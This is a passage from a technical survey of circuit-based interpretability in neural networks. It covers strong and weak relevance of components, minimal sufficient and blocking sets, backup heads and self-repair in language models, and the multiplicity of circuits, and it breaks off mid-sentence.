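The all-relevant set, {S, A, B}, matches what Chang and Bergen call the relevant parts of a model. Wang and colleagues' minimality test also tests relevance. If removing v from a circuit C makes a difference once K has been removed, then removing v makes the same difference in the full model once K and everything outside C have been removed. Every component that passes is therefore at least weakly relevant in the full model, but the test can't show whether the circuit omits other relevant components.

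*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measure in circuit research. The analyst chooses a primary set of components, and the method measures how much more the output changes when each other component is removed after that set than when it is removed alone. In the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, removing three Name Mover Heads changed the logit difference by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the Name Movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

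When Gong and colleagues ranked all the other heads by this growth in effect, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact model. They also proved that measurements of individual components in an intact model can be insufficient to tell backups from irrelevant components. A perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same gradient and a single-ablation effect of zero, but still differ once the primary set is removed.

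The results depend heavily on the choice of primary set. When the researchers instead removed other trios of heads, matched to the Name Movers for depth and damage, the success rate fell to about 40%, below chance. Weak relevance is therefore hard to rule out, because a component is weakly relevant if *any* set R exposes it, and an experiment of this kind tries only one. The method is also specific to backups, since a component that matters equally before and after the removal shows no growth.

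### Three standards instead of two

The relations between these notions are simplest if adding components to a circuit never destroys the behaviour. Hadad and colleagues call this property monotonicity. It means that every circuit containing a sufficient circuit is also sufficient. If monotonicity holds, the full model shows the behaviour, and the fully ablated model does not, four results follow from the definitions.

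*A component is strongly relevant exactly when it is in every sufficient set.* If some sufficient set omits a component v, then by monotonicity the whole model without v is also sufficient, so v is not strongly relevant. Conversely, if v is not strongly relevant, the whole model without v is itself a sufficient set that omits v.

*The all-relevant set is the union of the minimal sufficient sets.* Suppose v belongs to a minimal sufficient set. If the experimenter keeps only that set, the behaviour survives, but also removing v stops it, so v is relevant. Conversely, suppose v makes a difference when the only other components kept are those in Z. Then Z ∪ {v} is sufficient and Z is not. The experimenter can then remove components from Z ∪ {v} until any further removal would stop the behaviour. The resulting minimal sufficient set must contain v, because otherwise it would lie inside Z, making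 Z sufficient.

A set is blocking exactly when it shares a component with every sufficient set. If the removed set shares no component with some sufficient set, that sufficient set is left intact and the behaviour survives. Conversely, if the behaviour survives the removal, the remaining components form a sufficient set that shares none with the removed set. The minimal blocking sets are therefore those that share a component with every sufficient set but would no longer do so if any one component were dropped.

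*The union of the minimal blocking sets is also the all-relevant set.* Suppose v belongs to a minimal blocking set. Removing the other members leaves the behaviour intact, and removing v as well stops it, so v is relevant. Conversely, suppose removing v makes a difference after a set of components R has been removed. Then R does not block the behaviour, but R ∪ {v} does. So R ∪ {v} contains a minimal blocking set, which must include v because no subset of R blocks the behaviour.

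In the toy example, the minimal sufficient sets are {S, A} and {S, B}, and the minimal blocking sets are {S} and {A, B}. The same components, S, A and B, appear in both collections. Hadad and colleagues proved a corresponding result about size: the smallest set that shares a component with every blocking set is a smallest circuit, and the smallest set that shares a component with every circuit is a smallest blocking set.

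The second result has no exact counterpart in feature selection, where the noisy X₄ was weakly relevant but belonged to no Markov boundary because X₂ predicted the target slightly better. A network component only has to help some set pass a yes-or-no test, so a slightly worse substitute counts as much as a perfect one if the set passes with either.

There are thus three standards for an explanation, and they can differ widely in size.

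| Standard | Question it answers | Toy example | Ten interchangeable heads | Chain of ten heads, all needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient set | What is enough to produce the behaviour? | {S, A} or {S, B} | any one | all ten |
| Minimal blocking set | What is enough to stop it? | {S} or {A, B} | all ten | any one |
| All-relevant set | What can make a difference? | {S, A, B} | all ten | all ten |

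The usual choice between a minimal circuit and a complete one leaves out the blocking set. If ten interchangeable heads support a behaviour, disabling it requires removing all ten, but a minimal circuit includes only one of them. None of the ten is strongly relevant, so the set of strongly relevant components can't replace the minimal circuit, the complete circuit or the blocking set.

The three sets can differ greatly in size. In *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a search procedure to find many different circuits for the same task in Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 476 heads and MLPs. For one subject in a multiple-choice exam, it found 14 circuits with a median size of 55 components. Only 7 components appeared in all 14 circuits, while 189 appeared in at least one. The search may have missed some circuits, and including them could only lower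 the first count and raise the second.

Experimenters have also measured blocking sets, though seldom under that name. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three small language models two-step riddles, including one about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". He selected 12 neurons for each riddle and overwrote them with their values from an easier question whose answer is "Simba". Overwriting all 12 made the model prefer the wrong answer in 28 of 32 riddle-model pairs. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* riddle, the smallest subset that changed the preference had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. A single neuron was enough in only 8 of the 28 pairs. In the other 20, none of the 12 neurons was strongly relevant, although together they formed a blocking set.

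Redundancy makes blocking sets larger. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports that destroying a model's ability to copy text required removing one or two heads in small models and early in training, but three in large models late in training.

The duality also shows how to interpret a common check, in which researchers remove a circuit from the full model to see whether the behaviour stops. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), accuracy fell to 0% for 69 of 75 circuits and to 0.44% for the other six. The paper calls this completeness, but Wang and colleagues test completeness differently. These results show that the circuits are blocking sets, not that they include every backup. If a behaviour has a strongly relevant component, every sufficient set contains it, so removing any sufficient set stops the behaviour. For example, {S, A} passes this test even though it omits B.

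*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further by removing a circuit and then searching the rest of the model for a replacement. In four models, the search found nothing that worked. The paper takes this as evidence that the circuit is not just one of many equivalent sets, but acknowledges that the search could have missed a more widely distributed backup. The test can also miss a small backup, because it detects only alternatives that share no component with the original circuit. Removing {S, A} leaves only B and D, neither of which works alone, so the search would not find {S, B}. To find B, the researcher would have to remove A and leave S in place.

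### When extra components do harm

Real networks often violate monotonicity. The IOI circuit, for example, includes heads that lower the score of the correct name. Suppose the toy network has a fifth component, E, that pushes against the right answer, so that S needs the help of both A and B when E is active. Each of the four results then fails:

- Removing A alone stops the behaviour, because B cannot outweigh E. A is now strongly relevant, yet {S, B} is sufficient without it.
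- E is weakly relevant, because once A is gone, removing E restores the behaviour. But E is in no minimal sufficient set.
- {A} is a blocking set, but it shares nothing with the sufficient set {S, B}.
- E is in no minimal blocking set either.

Any component in a minimal sufficient set or a minimal blocking set is still relevant, since that half of each argument did not use monotonicity. Collecting such sets will therefore never add an irrelevant component, but it can miss a relevant one such as E.

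A network can have many strongly relevant components even when one component is sufficient. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ combines six components by XOR. One component outputs x₂, two output x₁, two output x₁ ⊕ x₂, and one always outputs 0. The two matching pairs cancel, so the network outputs x₂, and the component that outputs x₂ is sufficient by itself. But the first five components are all strongly relevant, because removing any one of them from the full network makes the output wrong for some inputs. Either a pair no longer cancels or the x₂ term is missing.

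Tsui and colleagues measured how often this problem arises in language models. They added random components to circuits that had passed their sufficiency test, then tested them again. The enlarged circuits failed 83% of the time in Qwen3-1.7B and 56% of the time in the larger Qwen3-8B. In the smaller model, adding more components worsened the match with the full model, while in the larger one most failures were close to the threshold. The test compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so a circuit can fail it and still give the right answer. Testing only the answer might produce fewer failures.

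Nam and colleagues looked for harmful heads directly. They attached an adjustable gate to every attention head in four Llama 3 models and tuned the gates to improve performance on a task, once with slight pressure to open the gates and once with slight pressure to close them. In both runs, gates on helpful heads stayed open and gates on interfering heads stayed closed, while gates on irrelevant heads opened or closed depending on the pressure. As expected, ablating the heads with the highest interference scores improved performance.

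A head's role could change between tuning runs, however. On a grammar task in the smallest model, 72.1% of heads scored as helpful in at least one of ten runs and 57.2% as interfering in at least one, so at least 29% scored as both. Nam and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. Some of the variation could also come from the tuning itself.

Researchers can restore monotonicity by changing what counts as sufficient. Tsui and colleagues describe a version in which a set is sufficient if any subset of it passes the original test. The minimal sufficient sets stay the same, and the four results hold again. Hadad and colleagues' definition of a blocking set has the same effect, because it requires that no subset of the remaining components be a working circuit. In the example with E, {A} then no longer blocks the behaviour, because {S, B} remains. But E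 now counts as irrelevant, even though E is why removing A stops the behaviour. The revised test describes what the remaining components could do without the harmful ones, rather than what they actually do.

The other remedy is a stricter test. Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds if a circuit must match the model for every value the other components could take over a range of inputs, including mixtures of values from different inputs. Such a circuit already matches the model when any component outside it takes its normal value, so adding that component cannot break the match. Under this test {S, B} is not sufficient, because it fails when E is active, and {S, A, B} becomes the only minimal sufficient set. They have applied the test to small image classifiers, since current verification tools cannot handle the largest models.

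### How relevance depends on the experiment

Even when monotonicity holds, a component's class depends on how the experimenter tests it. Changing only the ablation method can reverse the result, as it did for the position edge in Miller and colleagues' tiny transformer. Yavuz found the same effect in a trained language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which had to choose between two capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with values from other questions barely changed the preference, because the values were almost the same for every question.

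The effect is sometimes smaller. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a search for sufficient sets returned a median of 16 components when the rest were set to zero and 18 when the rest were replaced in a way that kept activations within their normal range.

Which components seem relevant also depends on the choice of inputs. *Through the Looking Glass* finds circuits for single predictions and warns that a set of eight components is what is needed for one token, not for the whole transformer. Yavuz found that the neurons selected for one riddle had similar effects when he reworded it but much weaker effects on other riddles. Averaging over many inputs can hide components that matter for only a few of them. A head that the model needs for one sentence in twenty will look irrelevant if a circuit has to succeed only 90% of the time.

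The threshold has a less obvious effect. Suppose that, when S is active, A adds 2 to the logit difference and B adds 1.

| Score required | Minimal sufficient sets | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {S, A} and {S, B} | weakly relevant | weakly relevant |
| 2 | {S, A} | strongly relevant | irrelevant |
| 3 | {S, A, B} | strongly relevant | strongly relevant |

As the required score rises, B goes from weakly relevant to irrelevant to strongly relevant, although the network has not changed. Removing the threshold would not solve the problem, because if any change in the score counted, A and B would both be strongly relevant, and so would almost every component of a real model.

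He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, counted a set of units in a small recurrent network as sufficient if copying the set's values from another input made the network give that input's answer more than 90% of the time. Between two training checkpoints, the smallest sufficient set shrank from four units to three because the best set of three crossed the 90% threshold. The network's accuracy was at or near 100% throughout. Sampling error makes borderline cases harder to judge. In language models, simple estimates from 100 prompts led to false claims about circuit size 38% of the time when the true value was near the threshold.

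The result also depends on the size of the components. Treating A and B as one unit makes that unit strongly relevant and hides the redundancy. A merged unit is strongly relevant exactly when its parts together form a blocking set. A circuit made of edges can be sparse in edges and still include every head. Mahale found that 1,000 edges drawn at random from GPT-2 small, about 3% of the total, touch all 156 heads and MLPs.

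Mahale also tested the combined effect of such choices by running circuit discovery on the IOI task under thousands of combinations of published settings. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined edges. The ablation method and the choice of corrupted inputs, acting together, accounted for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size. But the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, so many pairs could not overlap much. The discovery methods are also approximate, so the 4% reflects errors in discovery as well as real differences in what is relevant.

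### Necessary and relevant features in logic

Researchers who use formal logic to explain classifiers have developed almost the same ideas for input features. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is necessary if it belongs to every such explanation, relevant if it belongs to at least one, and irrelevant if it belongs to none.

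*Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) gives an example with the same structure as the toy network. A decision tree recommends films based on their length, rating, year and whether they are historical. The tree's decision on one 90-minute film has two minimal explanations, length with rating and length with year. Length is therefore necessary, like S. Rating and year are relevant but not necessary, like A and B, and the historical label is irrelevant, like D.

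| Position in the minimal sets | Term for components | Term in logic |
|---|---|---|
| In all of them | strongly relevant | necessary (and relevant) |
| In some but not all | weakly relevant | relevant but not necessary |
| In none | irrelevant | irrelevant |

The match holds for components when monotonicity holds. Monotonicity always holds in the logical setting, because a guarantee that covers every value of the free features still holds after fixing one more of them. The strict test of Hadad and colleagues ensures monotonicity for circuits in much the same way. Huang and colleagues also prove that a feature is necessary exactly when varying it alone, with all the others fixed, can change the prediction. This takes one check, which corresponds to ablating one component in the full model. Deciding whether a feature is relevant is harder in general.

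Blocking sets also have a counterpart in contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that can change the prediction if their values change. Huang and colleagues note that these are dual to the explanations that guarantee the prediction. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) concludes from this that an irrelevant feature matters neither for keeping the prediction nor for changing it.

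These definitions all concern a single input. Capdevielle and Cifuentes add one for the classifier as a whole, calling a feature useful if changing it alone would change the prediction for at least one possible input. Every relevant feature is useful. For example, if length and rating form a minimal explanation of a recommendation, length alone does not guarantee it, so the tree must reject some other possible film of the same length. Giving that film the recommended film's rating would reverse the decision, so rating is useful.

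This argument does not carry over to components. It assumes that feature values can be freely combined into a new input, but a network's input fixes the values of all its components together. B is decisive only when A is inactive. If A is active on every input that activates S, then B is not decisive for any input unless someone removes A.

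## How much redundancy do trained language models contain?

Researchers first found backup components by accident. After identifying the three Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues removed them together to check whether they had missed any copies. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They again measured what each head sends directly to the output, which was how they had found the Name Movers, and saw that other heads were now supplying the name. They kept the eight with the largest effects and called them Backup Name Mover Heads.

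Before the removal, four of the eight heads behaved much like Name Movers, two copied both names about equally, and two attended mainly to the repeated name. Some of the heads that took over had already been helping slightly. After the removal, the two heads that normally push against the right answer both pushed less, and one began to help. So even in this first case, the compensation included both increased help and reduced opposition.

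### The Hydra effect and self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model with about 60 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The *direct effect* is what a layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The *total effect* is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation also removes some of the input to later layers.

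This happened because later layers compensated. In one example, resampling attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the preferred answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The balance between them depended on depth, and by layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from the MLPs.

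Both studies used narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead removed single attention heads from several families of models while the models read ordinary training text. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the removed head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head. We therefore can't infer much about any one prediction from averages such as 70%.

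Part of this repair comes from layer normalization rather than from other components taking over. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains has a larger effect on the logits. Even a head in the last layer, with only normalization after it, can therefore appear to be repaired. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. The ablation method also affects how often the rescaling favours repair. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, it did so on all the tokens examined under zero ablation and on 91% under resampling.

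### Taking over or letting go

The other responses also need separating, because two quite different mechanisms can produce the same measurement. Suppose a head P adds 1 to the score and unrelated components add 2. In one network, a backup B adds nothing while P works and 0.7 when P is gone. In another, an eraser N reads P's output and cancels 0.7 of it, so it has nothing to cancel when P is gone. Removing P lowers the score by 0.3 in both networks. Rushing and Nanda use the second case to explain what they call anti-erasure.

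| Score after removing | Network with backup B | Network with eraser N |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| P | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| B or N | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| P and B, or P and N | 2.0 | 2.0 |

P contributes 1 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.3 in both networks, so the measured self-repair is 0.7. To tell the networks apart, the experimenter must also remove the component that responded to P's removal. Removing B after P lowers the score by another 0.7, whereas removing N after P changes nothing. B is a backup and is weakly relevant, because the score does not depend on it until P is gone. N lowers the score only while P is present.

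Gong and colleagues' method separates the two, because removing P makes B's effect grow and N's shrink. Its success in picking out the IOI backups is therefore good evidence that these heads, as a group, take over. They also held the selected heads at their normal outputs after removing the Name Movers, and the logit difference fell sharply. This shows that the change in these heads matters, but it is weaker evidence of a backup, because freezing an eraser would also lower the logit difference. Adding the selected heads to a circuit that lacked them cut its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24, so about half of the gap remained.

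The pattern extends beyond IOI. In 11 of 12 further cases, growth in a component's effect went together with separately measured repair. In eight other models from six architecture families, completing a circuit with the paper's method worked better than adding the same number of random components.

McGrath and colleagues did not ablate the layers that compensated, and they note that finding out what those layers replace would require several simultaneous ablations. The attention layers in the Hydra effect look like B and the late MLPs like N, but only the direct effects support this reading. Rushing and Nanda found that the neurons responsible for most of the repair in the final MLP layer were usually erasers and differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was greatest.

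### Were these components already active?

"Backup" suggests a part that switches on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. Rather than simply delete this core signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (its normal value) through 0 (no information about the answer) to −1 (its value for the opposite statement). They then measured how much each later component r contributed at each strength. A part that switches on should stay flat and then rise. The contributions instead followed a nearly straight line,

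E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ,

where own_r is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ_r is how strongly it responds to the core.

Of the 81 later components Ahmad and colleagues examined, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 had a negative slope, meaning their contribution rose as the core weakened. Lines fitted to three strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between fairly well, although other smooth curves might have done so too. The 52 should not be taken as typical of whole models, because the team had selected components whose weights were linked to words for truth or falsehood. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line with a negative slope.

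This is a good argument against a hidden switch, but a negative slope alone does not distinguish backups from erasers. If B and N both respond linearly, each has a slope of −0.7. As P's signal disappears, B's contribution rises from 0 to 0.7, and N's rises from −0.7 to 0. They differ in own_r, the contribution that remains at λ = 0. A component can therefore respond continuously to the core and still be weakly relevant, provided that its contribution is negligible normally but not after the damage.

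Opposition between components is common in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of the previous layer's output. The reversal grew when they strengthened the earlier layer's output and shrank when they weakened it. If someone ablates a layer in such a model, the next layer will appear to compensate simply because it has less to correct. But this cannot explain the backup heads in IOI, because GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern.

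### Why would a model have backups?

Wang and colleagues suspected that models learn to compensate for missing components because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors networks that still work without them. But Google DeepMind trained its Chinchilla model without dropout, and that model still compensated, so dropout is not necessary. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training might sometimes break components, with a similar effect.

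Rushing and Nanda's "iterative inference" hypothesis is that successive layers refine a running prediction, and several heads can perform the same task. If the task has not been done when one of these heads reads the residual stream, that head does it and writes a signal that it is complete. If an experimenter removes that head, the signal is missing, so the next capable head performs the task. This would explain backup behavior without assuming that backup heads exist to compensate for damage. In support, Rushing and Nanda observed that the backup heads also copy names in ordinary text, and that these heads start copying names in IOI sentences when given the input that the Name Movers normally receive. The hypothesis does not fit every case. For instance, heads that detect repeated sequences do not seem to have backups.

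If this is right, B is a backup only for a particular task. A study limited to IOI sentences would find that B contributes almost nothing, while one using a wider range of text would detect its contribution. Whether an explanation should include B would then depend on the inputs the explanation is meant to cover.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Removing a few chosen heads doesn't show how other combinations would behave. In small groups, researchers can test every combination. Yavuz did so with the 12 neurons selected for each two-step riddle, such as the one in which "Simba" replaced "Scar". He searched the 4,096 subsets for pairs of minimal ones that shared no neurons but each changed the preferred answer.

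| Model | Riddles where all 12 neurons changed the answer | Of these, riddles with two disjoint subsets that did so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Each of the disjoint subsets is a blocking set for the original answer, "Scar", so any two of them give an experimenter two separate places to stop the behaviour. This is nearly the opposite of having spare parts for producing "Scar". A chain of components that are all needed can also be blocked in separate places, and it has no redundancy. The subsets are redundant only as alternative ways of producing "Simba".

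The better evidence of redundancy in the original behaviour comes from the 20 of 28 cases in which no single neuron was enough to change the answer. In those cases, every neuron in a minimal subset is weakly relevant. But the neurons seem to each contribute part of the effect rather than act as backups for one another. A subset's joint effect was about 80% of the sum of its neurons' separate effects, whereas removing backups together should do *more* damage than the sum. However, Yavuz chose half of the neurons for their individual effects and the rest by an estimate of those effects, so a dormant backup was unlikely to be included.

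Disjoint subsets were more common when the model's confidence was low. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the original logit difference was below 4, and in 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results and calls the finding exploratory. The same pattern would appear if the neurons' effects simply added up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the logit difference by 0.5. If it starts at 1.8, any four neurons can reverse it, and the 12 neurons can be split into three disjoint groups of four. If it starts at 3.8, eight are needed, and no two groups of eight can be disjoint. The number of disjoint subsets therefore reflects the model's confidence as well as its internal organization.

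The ablation method can also create apparent redundancy. In Yavuz's test with capital cities, zero ablation and resampling disagreed about the same 12 neurons. These neurons supplied a nearly constant signal, with no sign of information about the particular city. Zero ablation removes this signal. Under that method, the neurons' effects added up almost perfectly, the same group worked on new questions, and in 8 of 10 questions, disjoint subsets each produced at least half of the full effect. Resampling leaves the signal in place, so the effect disappears, along with the alternative subsets that seemed to produce it.

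### An existing route or a new one?

Retraining can also make a model seem more redundant than it originally was. Researchers sometimes replace part of a model with something simpler and then retrain the model to restore its performance. If the retrained model works without the original part, it may be using an alternative route that already existed or one that retraining created.

Somani (2026) faced this problem in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, with a modified model the size of GPT-2 small. The model had to close a quotation with the right mark, single or double, in each of 1,280 prompts. Somani replaced the attention patterns of two heads in the selected circuit with short explicit rules, so that a program could check the circuit's behaviour exactly. After retraining, the model answered every prompt correctly, but it also did so with both heads removed. The rules were therefore not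 responsible for the behaviour they were supposed to explain.

To find out where the alternative route had come from, Somani tested the model from before the replacement. Removing the two original heads left 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correct (98.1%). Installing the rules without retraining and then removing them gave the same number. Most of the alternative route therefore already existed in the original model, and retraining only extended it to the remaining 24 prompts. Removing the whole selected circuit left 710 correct answers, not far above the 640 expected from guessing, so the route probably depended on other parts of that circuit.

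Somani then changed the retraining so that it could not add a new route. He froze every parameter outside the two heads and recorded a hash, a digital fingerprint that would reveal any change to them. The remaining parameters affect the output only through the two heads, so with the heads removed, the retrained model must behave exactly as it did without them before retraining. Any route that survives their removal must therefore have existed already. After this restricted retraining, the full model answered all 1,280 prompts correctly, and with the heads removed it answered 1,256 correctly.

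The model had no layer normalization, so rescaling cannot explain this result. When Somani ran only the circuit, removing one of the two heads reduced the number of correct answers to 640. The pair is therefore needed when the other components are absent, but the model can do without it on 98% of prompts when they are present. If the pair counts as one component, this is weak relevance in the strict sense. The experiment does not identify the components of the other route or show whether they were already contributing in the undamaged model. "Existing" here means present before retraining, not necessarily active before the removal.

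### A behaviour with no compact replacement

For some behaviours, researchers have not found a second circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* examines how four models choose between a person and a thing to complete phrases such as "The bridge was inspected by the" and "The bridge was flooded by the". The circuit found in each model reached at least 85% faithfulness. When the researchers removed that circuit and searched again, the best replacement recovered less than 0.05% of the behaviour.

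They then repeated the test after removing only the 20 highest-ranked edges, and the best replacement recovered between 1.6% and 5.6% of the behaviour. These 20 edges were unusually important, since ablating them left at most 5.6% of the behaviour, while ablating any other set of 20 that the researchers tried left at least 58%.

With the 20 edges ablated, the whole remaining model almost lost the behaviour, so no part of it could be expected to succeed unless harmful components were masking a working route. Under this ablation, a backup that bypasses all 20 edges is therefore unlikely, whether it is a compact duplicate or spread widely through the model.

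Backups that use some of the same edges would still go undetected, as B does in the toy example when S is also removed. The connection from the input to the first MLP could correspond to S here. It ranked among the most important edges, and later components may all depend on the information it carries about the verb.

The ablation was also harsher than removal. It replaced each edge's value with the value from the opposite kind of sentence, so the edges carried evidence for the wrong answer. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, this corresponds to −1, while removal corresponds to 0. A backup that could replace a missing signal might be too weak to overcome an opposing one. Replacing each value with an average, as Wang and colleagues did for IOI, would be a fairer test of whether a backup can take over.

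### Which findings show weak relevance?

Seeing a component change after an ablation is not enough to show weak relevance, since erasers and normalization respond as well.

| Finding | Weak relevance in the strict sense? |
|---|---|
| IOI backup heads (Wang and colleagues; Gong and colleagues) | Yes for the group, if the threshold ignores the small effects some heads have normally |
| Neurons in the two-step riddles (Yavuz) | Yes in 20 of 28 cases, but because they share a load |
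| Two quotation heads (Somani) | Yes for the pair on 98% of prompts; the substitutes are unidentified |
| Attention layers in the Hydra effect (McGrath and colleagues) | Plausible, but nobody removed the compensating layers too |
| Erasing MLPs and neurons (McGrath and colleagues; Rushing and Nanda) | Not as backups; they oppose the answer in the intact model and stop when their target is gone |
| Rescaling by normalization (Rushing and Nanda) | No; the ablation itself causes it |
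| Neurons in the capital-city questions (Yavuz) | No sign of it under resampling; zero ablation removes a constant signal |
| Animacy circuits (*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*) | None found, but the test could not detect backups that share the core edges |

An all-relevant explanation of IOI would have to include the backup heads. It would also have to include any erasers that can change the result, labeled as components that work against the answer. Researchers should correct their measurements for the repair that normalization produces rather than list normalization as another component. A researcher who added every component that changed after an ablation would mix backup heads, erasers and normalization effects, and would overstate how many substitutes the model has.

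## Does a behaviour have one minimal circuit or many?

The toy network has two minimal sufficient sets, {S, A} and {S, B}. Researchers tend to speak of "the IOI circuit", as if each behaviour had only one circuit. Whether that is justified depends on how common such alternatives are in trained networks and whether a better test could rule out all but one.

### Two copies of one component

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through the simplest case. The network has an input X, which is 0 or 1, two components that copy it, and an output that is 1 if either copy is 1:

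A = X, B = X, Y = A OR B

Y therefore always equals X. The table shows what each candidate circuit outputs, both normally and when an experimenter forces one component to a fixed value. Ablation sets every component outside a circuit to 0, so intervening on those components doesn't change the circuit's output.

| | No intervention | A set to 0 | A set to 1 | B set to 0 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
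| Full network | X | X | 1 | X | 1 |
| {A, B} | X | X | 1 | X | 1 |
| {A} | X | **0** | 1 | X | **X** |
| {B} | X | X | **X** | **0** | 1 |
| Empty circuit | **0** | **0** | **0** | **0** | **0** |

Faithfulness depends only on the column without interventions, where {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all perfect. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied. No rule that treats A and B alike can break the tie, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

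Interventions on single components do distinguish the candidates, since only {A, B} matches the network in every column. Setting A to 0 rules out {A} in the same way as the completeness test of Wang and colleagues with K = {A}. Setting B to 1 also rules it out, because the network responds and {A} does not. Adding interventions can never increase the number of candidates that match perfectly, but in a large network researchers may not know which interventions would separate the alternatives.

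The remaining set, {A, B}, is the all-relevant set. Once researchers fix the inputs, the ablation method and the threshold, each component either matters under some condition or does not, so there is exactly one all-relevant set. There can be more than one answer only when researchers look for a minimal set.

### Every circuit in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the possible circuit explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible subgraph as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron in it. An average of 536 assignments fitted each circuit's activations, which gave 45,543 explanations in total.

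As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

These counts overstate how many *minimal* circuits there are because they include every circuit that works, even one that is just a smaller working circuit plus harmless extra components. However, Méloux and colleagues report that preferring sparser circuits did not single out one explanation.

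### Twenty circuits for one task

Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model, but a search can look for alternatives deliberately. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this with GPT-2 small. They used DiscoGP, a method that gives each edge e an adjustable number l_e and tunes all these numbers together. The function σ converts l_e into a value between 0 and 1, which says how strongly the search favours keeping the edge. The search rewards circuits that perform the task, use few edges and leave the rest of the model unable to perform it. After finding a circuit R, Chen and colleagues searched again with an extra penalty:

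L_overlap(R) = (1/|E|) · Σ over edges e in R of σ(l_e)

Here |E| is the number of edges in the model. The penalty applies to edges reused from R, so the search tends to select other edges if they work equally well. All edges outside the circuit are set to zero.

On IOI, this produced one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both predicted the right name every time, yet they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges found in either circuit. Although Chen and colleagues describe this small overlap as close to chance, it is about twice the roughly 46 edges that two random sets of these sizes would share.

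The penalty accounts for much of the difference. Two runs that differed only in their random starting points shared 18.5% of their edges. On eight other sets of grammar and programming prompts, the overlap was 20% to 26% without the penalty and 5% to 11% with it.

Chen and colleagues then ran the IOI search 20 times. The circuits had 929 edges on average, and all reached at least 98.8% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 different edges, of which only 11 appeared in every circuit. Requiring an edge to appear in every circuit is a strict test for a common core, because an edge with a 90% chance of being included in each run would have only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20.

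The circuits overlap more in their nodes than in their edges, but this is only weak evidence that they rely on the same parts. The pair that shared 4.1% of their edges shared 64% of their nodes. However, each circuit used about 70% of the model's nodes, and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%.

### The three-edge core

Starting from the 11 common edges, Chen and colleagues looked for the smallest subset that could still do the task. They found a chain of three:

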